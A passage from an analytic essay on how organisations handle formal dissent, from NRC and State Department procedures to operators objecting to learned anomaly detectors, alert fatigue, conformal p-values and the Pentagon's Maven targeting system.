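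The NRC normally appoints a three-person panel to review a differing professional opinion, with one member chosen from a list that the objector may supply (NRC, 2023). The panel is not supposed to consider the objector's qualifications or motives. Its conclusions do not bind the manager who makes the decision. An objector who wants to stay anonymous can file through a manager who agrees to act for them.

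These reviews have been slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde power station, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only one generator, and at least one NRC employee filed a differing professional opinion against the agency's approval. The 2023 rules set a goal of 135 business days, or about 189 calendar days, for such a case. A review that long would have ended about four months after the 62 days were up.

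In March 2026 the NRC shortened its targets for resolving formal dissents. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), non-concurrences had taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff first rank an objection by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already answered it. Reviewers then work only on that objection until they finish.

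The new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days in two trials. Two cases are too few to show that the faster reviews are as good as the slower ones, and the official who described them was responsible for the change. But much of the old delay came from reviewers fitting the work around their normal jobs, and removing that delay need not make a review less careful.

### Diplomats and intelligence agencies

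The State Department's Dissent Channel came out of the Vietnam War. In February 1971 the department gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, and in April 1972 it created the channel, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). Employees use it to challenge foreign policy, not management decisions. The department's Policy Planning Staff has to acknowledge a message within two days, and the author should get a reply within 30 to 60 days, but the procedure doesn't suspend the policy in the meantime.

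On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly. Kabul fell on 15 August. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read the message and that the department had replied. A reply on the sixtieth day would have arrived nearly four weeks after Kabul fell.

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint view of US intelligence agencies on a subject, but an agency that disagrees can have its own view included. The analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 also require analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An individual analyst has no right to a printed dissent, but can take a complaint about biased analysis to an ombudsman.

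The October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows that printing a dissent does not ensure that readers see it or know who holds it. Most agencies thought that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, correctly thought they were probably not, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. A public version issued days later reported only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not tell that these included the government's centrifuge experts. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the full estimate.

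The table compares the procedures. The NRC deadlines are the targets announced in 2026, and the other NRC rules date from 2020 and 2023.

| Procedure | Who may file | Who answers, and by when | Does the decision wait? | Protection | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Staff who helped write or review the draft, or must approve it | The manager above the signer, in 11–15 business days | Normally | Ban on reprisals, and no blame for delay | About 10 a year or fewer, counting both NRC procedures |
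| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, after a panel reports, in 11–21 business days | No, the position is already in force | Ban on reprisals, and an option to stay unnamed | Included above |
| NASA formal dissent | Any team member | The next level of management, with no fixed number of days | If possible, but the manager can proceed at risk | Ban on suppression and retribution | No measures except staff surveys, as of 2018 |
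| State Department Dissent Channel | US citizen employees | Policy Planning Staff, in 30–60 days | No | Ban on reprisals, and confidentiality | 4 officers in 1972; 5 cables in one year in the 1980s |
| Dissent in an intelligence estimate | An agency | Nobody, because it goes to the readers | No | The agency takes responsibility, not the analyst | Two departments disputed the tubes in 2002 |

Only non-concurrence normally holds up the decision, which is acceptable because it deals with documents. The other procedures let the decision-maker proceed, which prevents a mistaken objection from causing harmful delay but can make a correct one useless.

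### What the procedures achieve

Nobody knows how often formal dissent leads to better decisions. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed the NRC's two procedures and compared them with those of other organisations. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured success only through staff surveys, if at all. The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the NRC should keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal way to be heard.

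The number of objections is a poor measure because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. When use of the Dissent Channel fell in the 1980s, the head of the Foreign Service suggested the decline might be a sign of success, but the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reports that many officers said they were afraid to use it. A low count can also hide widespread doubt. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* cites senior US diplomats and military officials who expressed profound doubts about the war in Afghanistan in confidential interviews with a government watchdog.

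Dissenters have some reason to fear punishment. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's Cyprus office, used the Dissent Channel to oppose Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's Cyprus policy. He lost that post within days, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, and waited five months for a reply that only acknowledged his message. His career later recovered. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998), anyone who retaliates may face disciplinary action, but an employee in Boyatt's position would still have to show that the move was retaliation.

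The evidence on reprisals at the NRC is harder to interpret. In the agency's 2015 staff survey, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, argues from these figures that fear was widespread. The agency concluded in its own study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), that fear of reprisal may keep people quiet but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisals were pervasive.

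Both readings fit the survey. Several employees may have heard about the same incident, so the 20% figure does not show how many reprisals took place. But employees decide whether to speak up based on what they have heard, and a single well-known case can silence a whole office. Lochbaum worked for an advocacy group that often criticised the agency, and the agency was studying itself.

Harrison's comparison also suggests two inexpensive improvements, both used at the FDA. Managers there must explain in a memorandum why they decided against a recommendation. The agency also made differing opinions much more visible, and its survey results then improved. Staff who see that an objection received a proper answer have some reason to expect the same for theirs, although better survey results do not show that decisions improved.

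### Critics by appointment

An organisation that worries about objections going unheard can give someone the job of objecting. Israel's military intelligence did this after the war of October 1973. On 1 and 3 October that year, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's southern command, wrote that an Egyptian exercise near the Suez Canal might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the papers on, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

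Acting on such warnings had also caused problems. In May 1973 Israel's commanders put their forces on alert although the head of military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, which made him more credible in October, when he wrongly gave the same reassurance.

After the war, military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its analysts' conclusions. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that its members are experienced officers whom other analysts respect. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Under that arrangement, Siman-Tov's papers would not have needed his superior's permission. The unit also writes about dangerous changes that the rest of the organisation thinks unlikely.

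On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. People at several levels had expressed doubts about the official view that Hamas did not want a war:

- *Observers.* Soldiers who watched the Gaza fence through cameras had been reporting unusual training and other activity near it for months. Survivors told journalists that their superiors had dismissed the reports.
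- *An analyst.* Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023) that Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched it. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary, and suggested that they "wait patiently".
- *The appointed critics.* Israeli media have reported that the devil's-advocate unit itself questioned, in the weeks before the attack, whether Hamas was really deterred.

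The army's own inquiries, summarized publicly in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred, and that the army had not thought an invasion on this scale realistic. Officers noticed and discussed suspicious signs the night before the attack, but they did not expect an immediate assault. The security service Shin Bet acknowledged in a summary published in March 2025 that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 and had not made it a scenario to prepare for.

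The signs looked less clear at the time than they do now. One of them, the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, had happened before without an attack. The army and Shin Bet were also investigating themselves. A committee led by retired Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and judged in November 2025 that several were inadequate. It also concluded that the army had failed to act on exceptionally good intelligence about the plan.

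The odds rule helps explain why a commander might hear an appointed critic and still change nothing. A critic whose job is to object will do so whether the official view is right or wrong. The objection alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any weight must come from the critic's evidence or proposed check. The analyst's disagreement was evidence in itself because it wasn't her job to disagree, and she could also cite the exercise.

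### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Laboratory research offers some support for appointing a critic. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people generally made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's advice than when they had only the advice.

In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether an appointed critic is as useful as someone who really disagrees. Groups discussed a compensation case. A sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the advocate personally held the view they had been told to argue.

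In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey gave 201 employees and managers an investment decision and let them choose further information to read. Groups tended to pick articles that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 135 groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so the group could find the right answer only by sharing it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when every member was wrong, and they did better still if one member already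 preferred the best candidate.

None of these groups was under attack, and all had time to talk, but the results suggest that a captain should first ask whether anyone really thinks the track is misidentified. If somebody does, that person should make the case. If nobody does, an assigned critic is probably better than none, provided the captain judges the evidence and not the fact that someone objected.

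### From weeks to minutes

Even the NRC's trial average of 7.5 business days is about 3,600 working minutes. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" on Vincennes had about three minutes, so a crew in that position can use only the parts of these procedures that take almost no time.

When time is short, a dissent procedure has to omit panels, appeals and preliminary discussions. It can't be confidential either, because everyone on a headset circuit recognises the speaker's voice. A long written record can wait until afterwards, as NASA allows in urgent cases.

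The ban on blaming objectors still works under time pressure because the captain can announce it before the watch. The NRC's version is especially suitable because it protects objectors from blame for the delay they cause as well as for the disagreement. The right to go to someone more senior also still works if there is an open radio circuit and the crew knows whom to call. Whether the crew delays the shot depends on halt rules that it has to settle in advance.

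A named person can still be made responsible for answering an objection, with one sentence in the control room instead of a signature on paper. NASA's joint list of agreed facts can also be cut to one sentence: "We both have it at 11,000 feet, and we disagree about whose it is." The captain then knows that another height reading won't settle the disagreement.

### A four-part form

The proposed short form below keeps these parts. It is filled in with what the Columbia engineers could have written on 21 January.

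| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The foam may have made a hole in the left wing. |
| Reason | It hit at about 500 miles an hour, and nobody has tested our damage model on a piece this big. |
| What would settle it | Photographs of the wing by tomorrow, or a spacewalk if they are unclear. |
| Who answered | Name, time, yes or no, and why. |

A *claim* that names an alternative is harder to miss than the hints that junior pilots tended to give in Fischer and Orasanu's research. No experiment has shown that this wording leads to better decisions about sensor data.

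The NRC and NASA both ask objectors for a reason, which helps the decision-maker see whether the objection rests on a new source. But people can give a convincing reason for a mistaken belief, as the "bladder effect" on Deepwater Horizon showed. A form that rewards clear reasons could therefore make some wrong objections more persuasive.

Several disasters support asking what check would settle a disagreement. Rocha wanted photographs, and Captain Herrick asked for a complete evaluation before the United States retaliated in the Gulf of Tonkin. The colonel who told the analyst to wait patiently in July 2023 could have written down what he was waiting for and when he would look again. These cases were chosen in hindsight, so they cannot show how often naming a check would help. It did not help Rocha or Herrick, because the people in charge went ahead without the check.

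The fourth part, *who answered*, is meant to prevent that. Ham would have had to sign a refusal and give a reason, such as her belief that nothing could be done. Someone might then have asked whether she was right. The evidence for this part is the NRC's signature rule and the FDA's memorandum, but neither agency has measured whether its rule improves decisions.

The form could also silence an operator who knows that something looks wrong but can't suggest a check. The crew would then be asking the objector for proof again. "I don't know" therefore has to be an acceptable answer to the second and third parts, and the decision-maker then has to find a check or explain why there is no time for one.

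An operator might say, "7012 may be an airliner. It's climbing. Ask the carrier." These first three parts take about five seconds to say, and the captain's reply completes the form. A navy could compare crews trained to use the form with crews speaking as they normally do, in simulations that include harmless aircraft and attackers. If the form raised the share of harmless aircraft spared from 50% to 70%, a trial would need about 90 independent encounters with harmless aircraft in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. The trial would also have to count the attackers that each group let through.

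## When the detector is a learned model

Engineers wrote the rules that the Aegis and Patriot systems used to label aircraft. For a learned detector, engineers instead supply examples, and software adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its output fits them. An operator can still object to what the detector reports, but cannot point to a written rule and say that it doesn't apply.

### From normal data to an alarm

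One common design, the autoencoder, compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. Engineers train it only on normal cases, so it rebuilds those well and most unusual ones badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score.

In an invented example, a radar beside a runway measures the distance and height of arriving aircraft. An aircraft on a normal approach is 300 feet up for every nautical mile it has left to fly, so at 10 nautical miles it is at 3,000 feet.

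1. *Fit.* Engineers train the detector on thousands of normal arrivals. It ends up keeping one number for each aircraft, in effect its position along the usual path, and rebuilds both distance and height from that number.
2. *Score.* The detector compares each new aircraft with its rebuilt version, counting 300 feet as one mile:
   score = (distance − rebuilt distance)² + (height − rebuilt height)²
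   It rebuilds an aircraft at 10 miles and 9,000 feet as one at 20 miles and 6,000 feet, the nearest point on the usual path. Both measurements are off by 10, so the score is 100 + 100 = 200. An aircraft at 10 miles and 3,300 feet scores only 0.5.
3. *Alarm.* Engineers score some normal arrivals that they kept out of the training. If one in a thousand scores above 8, a threshold of 8 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

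A real autoencoder may have hundreds of inputs and a normal pattern too complicated to draw, but it goes through the same steps.

A written rule gives an operator more specific grounds for objection than a learned model's score does. On Vincennes, the software's "assumed enemy" rule covered only aircraft above 55,000 feet, so an operator could show that it didn't apply by showing that a track was at 12,000 feet. A score of 200 comes with no such condition to check. The operator could ask which measurement caused the score, but in this example distance and height contribute 100 each. Many normal aircraft are 10 miles out, and only the height is unusual for that distance. Someone relying on that breakdown could end up checking a correct distance reading.

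The operator can still dispute what went into the detector. The training data may have left out medical helicopters, which descend more steeply, or the height reading may be wrong. The operator can also dispute how others interpret the score. It measures only how unusual an aircraft is, so a lost student pilot could score higher than an attacker.

### A thousand alarms a day

Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computers for break-ins, already use detectors like this. Analysts open each alarm and decide whether it indicates an attack. Every dismissal is an objection to what the alarm seems to show, so a busy analyst may object hundreds of times a week.

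Suppose a centre handles a million events a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and raises an alarm for 0.1% of harmless events.

| Events in a day | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless events | About 1,000 | About 999,000 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the detector works. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, but the odds start at about 1 in 100,000, so they rise to only about 1 in 100.

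Alerts linked to true attacks can be much rarer in real centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where they made up about 0.01% of daily alerts, a hundredth of the share in the example.

An analyst who dismisses every alarm unread is right 99% of the time and catches no attacks, so a manager can learn almost nothing about an analyst's judgement from a good record of dismissals. A dismissal is worth taking seriously when it comes with a reason somebody could check, such as "That's the backup server, and it copies these files every night at two."

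Suppose instead that the analyst investigates properly, correctly dismisses 98% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. The analyst then escalates about 29 alarms, and nearly 9 of them are attacks. A senior colleague can take each escalated alarm seriously. But the analyst still misses one real attack a day among the 981 dismissed alarms.

At five minutes each, 1,010 alarms take 84 hours, or between ten and eleven eight-hour shifts. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alarm, skimming by severity, or relying too much on the tool's severity score. Suppression is the most dangerous of these because it makes a sensible dismissal permanent. If an analyst tells the system to ignore the backup server, an intruder who later takes over that server can copy files without setting off an alarm.

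The centre could raise the threshold instead. If that cut false alarms to 100 a day but lowered detection to 80%, the analysts would have time to investigate every alarm, but two attacks a day would trigger no alarm. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many attacks the tired analysts were missing before.

### What a p-value of 0.005 promises

A raw score of 200 means little to an operator. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn any such score into a number with a definite meaning. Engineers set aside some normal cases for calibration, score them, and compare the new case with them:

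p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) ÷ (number of calibration cases + 1)

If four of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new aircraft, the conformal p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005.

This works because, if the new aircraft is normal, it is one more draw from the same source as the other 999 and is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. Its chance of ranking in the top five is then 5 in 1,000, so a p-value of 0.005 means that a normal aircraft would look at least this odd once in 200 times.

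A p-value of 0.005 does not mean that the aircraft has a 99.5% chance of being dangerous. A centre that raised an alarm at every p-value of 0.005 or below would get 5,000 false alarms from a million harmless events. With 999 calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and a threshold set there would still produce the thousand false alarms a day in the earlier example.

The promise also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Bates and colleagues show that a team with an unlucky set can keep getting too many false alarms. They offer a stricter version that holds, with a probability the team chooses, for the set it actually has, but this version sometimes misses more real outliers.

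All of this depends on today's data resembling the calibration data, and the most useful objection is that they don't. Suppose a technician moved the radar five miles back from the runway and nobody adjusted the software. A normal aircraft at 10 miles and 3,000 feet now appears at 15 miles and 3,000 feet and scores 12.5, which is above the threshold of 8. Every normal arrival sets off the alarm. But an aircraft that is 1,500 feet too high at 10 miles appears at 15 miles and 4,500 feet, exactly on the usual path, and scores zero.

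An operator who knows no statistics can still give a reason to ignore the p-value, such as "They moved the radar on Tuesday." The decider can test this objection quickly if the system keeps recent scores, because about five of the last 100 routine aircraft should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 30 do, the calibration has failed. If five do, the move may not have mattered, although this test would not reveal a detector that had started to miss things.

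*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated designs, notes that statisticians have extended these p-values to cases where the data have shifted. The corrections need an estimate of how the mix of cases has changed. If the old data contain nothing like the new, the corrections can't help much, and somebody has to collect fresh calibration cases.

### Unfamiliar data, shared errors and drift

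A moved sensor is one way for experience with a detector to stop applying. Others are harder to notice.

Learned models can report high confidence on objects that were absent from their training data. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A typical classifier can make this mistake because it divides 100% among a fixed set of categories. If those are tank, truck and bus, it has to label a combine harvester as one of them. A confidence of 95% in "tank" then means only that the harvester resembles a tank more than it does a truck or a bus.

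Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. If two ships run the same software and both label a fishing boat a missile launcher, their agreement adds little evidence, even if each ship used its own camera. In June 1980 the warning posts realised that an attack was false partly because their displays disagreed, and identical models remove some of those disagreements. The US military has been moving towards shared systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports an official's statement that one platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Sharing a model also has a benefit, because once one objection is confirmed, every site that uses the model can be warned.

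Drift is slower. The world changes while the model stays the same, so the model becomes less accurate. Suppose the radar's distance reading creeps up by a tenth of a mile a week. Normal aircraft will not set off alarms for 40 weeks. But the score for an aircraft 1,500 feet too high, originally 12.5, falls to the threshold of 8 after ten weeks, and the aircraft stops triggering an alarm. For the next seven months the detector misses such aircraft and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Only someone who compares the detector with another source, or remembers that it used to catch these aircraft, has grounds to object.

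An adversary can aim for the same result. An attacker who flies the normal approach path scores zero, whatever the aircraft is carrying. Others use decoys to draw attention elsewhere, or change their behaviour so gradually that a retrained model treats it as normal. Operators therefore need to be able to object to a missing alarm, for example when nothing has flagged an aircraft but no flight is due.

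A model update can make a well-founded objection out of date. Suppose an analyst has learned that a model mistakes hay bales for vehicles. An overnight update may fix that and introduce an unnoticed error with greenhouses. The next day, the analyst wrongly objects that detected vehicles are hay bales and trusts the model's output on greenhouses. The watch briefing could include a line stating which version is running and what changed. An objection that names the version is also easier to judge later.

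### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Recent experiments suggest that having a model show its reasons can backfire, though designers often do this to make the model easier to question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

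Mark Steyvers and colleagues similarly found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated how often the models' answers were right. Longer explanations increased people's trust in the answers without making the answers more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence.

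That gives some support for showing confidence scores, if they are accurate. Showing them would not have helped with the Air Force model and its 90%. Even accurate scores may not improve the final decision. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people trust a model at the right times but did not improve their decisions. They suggested that a person also has to know something the model doesn't. A sailor who knows the IFF is broken would meet that condition.

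None of these volunteers was watching a radar or expecting an attack. Evidence from security work is also thin. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how such signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

The best recent field study suggests giving analysts evidence they can check. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, with two of the researchers working as analysts. They built an AI companion that looks up the addresses in an alarm, searches the logs and drafts a report, and they let other analysts use it for the last four months. It later added screenshots of each page it consulted. The analyst still decides how to close the case. The companion can only read data,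 so a mistaken run wastes time but doesn't change the centre's systems.

Analysts reused the companion's output in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues credit this largely to reports that were easy to verify. They estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time, based partly on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work used to take. But reuse does not show that analysts would have caught a bad draft. When almost every alarm is harmless, a companion that always wrote "harmless" would nearly always be right, and analysts could reuse nearly all of its reports. The researchers also found that analysts trusted the companion more after adjusting its instructions. The adjustments may have improved it, or the analysts may simply have grown comfortable with it. Planting some wrong drafts among the real ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

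### Maven's accuracy and speed

The best-documented military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many sources of data and helps officers select targets. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for a book.

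The first version of Project Maven's detection software, used in Somalia, was poor. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered and distracted the analysts. It also flagged everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. A contractor joined them and worked on details such as whether to mark an object with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. The analysts started using the software again, although more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

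Later figures are better but still not good. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, lists snow, thick foliage and decoys among the things that hinder it. The models may have improved since 2024, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors were false alarms or misses.

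These figures still give a rough idea of how much an analyst's objection should count. If identification is treated as a yes-or-no question and both kinds of error are equally common, Maven's "hostile" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5. An analyst's independent judgment of "not hostile" has a ratio of 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or 0.19. Together they multiply the odds that the target is hostile by 0.29, so the analyst's view should outweigh Maven's. Real identification has more than two possible answers, and the comparison fails if the analyst saw Maven's label first.

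Officers may have little time to form an independent view. An artillery targeter told Manson how he went through the suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He had little information about why the machine had flagged them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The same account reports that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Ten teams working around the clock on 5,000 targets would each have less than three minutes per target.

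An officer can check a run of detections carefully and still accept every one, which may be correct if the software is picking out a column of tanks on an open road. But the clicks would look the same if the officer hadn't examined the picture, so they can't later serve as evidence that a person checked.

Fewer people are also in a position to object. Manson told Hendrix that the targeting process she studied in 2023 and 2024 had people at six points. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points, and at another the human role was becoming supervisory. The Pentagon maintains that commanders still make the final decision. That keeps someone responsible, but a commander at the end of the process may not see the odd detail that an analyst in the middle would have questioned.

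Maven has had all the problems with unfamiliar data and updates described above. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its models were not adapted to snow or tanks, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Staff gathered new images and had companies retrain the models overnight. By May 2022 a US Army headquarters was regularly passing locations to Ukrainian forces, with 267 on its busiest day, Kraus writes. The updates clearly helped, but analysts had to keep relearning when to doubt the results.

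Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that laboratory tests do not show how people behave with a model under time pressure and in a hierarchy, or how much they over-rely on it.

### Summaries that drop a doubt

Reports differ on what language models do inside Maven. Military Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that CNN's sources said AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Manson says the language models speed up the steps after targets are found, but don't find targets by analysing images. These accounts are compatible if Claude processes text and other software analyses images.

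Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that Claude has turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. This task can remove objections. Suppose an analyst writes, "Two trucks beside the building, possibly a school; the image is 40 days old." A summary that reads "Two trucks beside the building" contains no false statement, but it gives the reader no reason to order a new photograph. Admiral Sharp did much the same to Captain Herrick's message in 1964. Software can do it to thousands of reports a day, and an officer who reads only the summaries would not know that anything was left out.

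No public account shows that Maven has lost a doubt this way, but there is evidence of the general problem from incident response. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts who worked with summaries of 50 real security incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read.

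A drafting partner may therefore be safer than an automatic summariser if the person has time to read the original. When there is no time, the system could bypass the summariser and copy the analyst's objections word for word to the top of every summary. A military could test either arrangement by giving the system 100 reports with known doubts and counting how many of those doubts reach the officer receiving the summaries.

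### Doubts that people missed

Learned systems can also notice what people overlook. During a raid in Somalia, Maven marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. According to Hendrix, this began to win over some of Maven's sceptics. The same software could also mark a child whom the screeners had missed, which would be a reason not to shoot.

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows why that would matter. It killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Air Force inspector general later said that the video had shown a child about two minutes before the strike, though the child was easy to miss. Maven played no part in the strike, but a member of its team argued afterwards that the ten would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone video sooner. Software that drew a box around the child would have given the crew a specific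 reason for doubt and about two minutes to act on it. However, we can only guess whether the software would have recognised the child and whether anyone would have stopped the strike.

Another member of the team told Manson that he had seen people fire on friendly troops in 2011, that an algorithm would never have done so, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The last claim is not true in general, since people were better at identifying objects in the 2024 figures.

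Finding an object is also different from knowing what it is. In October 2019, US forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, a correct detection led to civilian deaths because nobody established who was in the vehicle.

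Maven's overall effect on civilian deaths is unknown. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of US operations in Somalia, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm and reports that harm increased after it was introduced in 2017. Maven was not necessarily the cause, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the number of strikes rose.

A military could set up software to search planned strikes for signs of civilians or conflicts between sources, and to flag the doubtful ones. Checking the flags would take less work than in a security operations centre because there are far fewer cases. Suppose 5 of 1,000 planned strikes are aimed at the wrong place, and the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag about 54 strikes, 4 of them correctly. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take nine hours.

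The software would miss the fifth mistake. A planner who took the absence of a flag to mean the data was sound would be less likely to look for it, and might dismiss an analyst who had noticed something wrong. The display could show "no conflict found in these sources" and list them, so the analyst can point to what the software did not check.

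## Recording objections, reviewing them and correcting the model

An objection to a learned detector can still be useful after the decider has overridden it. If the operator was right, engineers can use the case to correct the model. Before retraining it, they need to know what data the detector received and what the operator saw, find out what the object really was, and label the case correctly. If the label repeats the detector's error, retraining will reinforce that error.

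### What a replay needs

Engineers replay a dispute by running the same data through the same version of the model. The example below uses the hypothetical runway radar that a technician moved five miles without anyone adjusting the software.

| What to save | Example | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 15 miles, 3,000 feet, read at 10:04:02 | The data may have been wrong or old |
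| Model version | 4.2 | Another version may give a different score |
| Score and threshold | 12.5, with an alarm above 8 | They show how narrowly the case set off the alarm |
| The screen | A red "ANOMALY" label and no score | The operator could react only to what the screen showed |
| The objection, word for word | "They moved the radar on Tuesday." | It names the fault to look for |
| The answer and who gave it | "Checking. Treat as unknown." | It shows whether the decider accepted, checked or overrode the objection |
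| Times | Alarm 10:04:03, objection 10:04:11, answer 10:04:15 | They show what each person could have known, and when |

A reviewer first reruns the saved input on version 4.2. If the score is not 12.5, either the log is wrong or something else changed the data. If the score matches, the reviewer corrects the distance to 10 miles and reruns it. The score drops to zero, which supports the operator's objection. The reviewer could not run this test from a log that contained only "anomaly, 10:04". Even the detailed Vincennes tapes lacked the captain's display and the headset conversation.

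Hospitals have begun to keep similar records. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, which creates a nine-field record each time a medical model runs. The fields cover most of the items in the table, though the list does not name the alarm threshold. The computer writes the first part of the record as the model starts, so a record exists even if the model fails. It can add the outcome and any feedback later, which suits objections because it may take months to find out whether an alarm was right.

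Such a log can confirm what operators say. Staff in a Swiss intensive care unit complained that a model raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and these early alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

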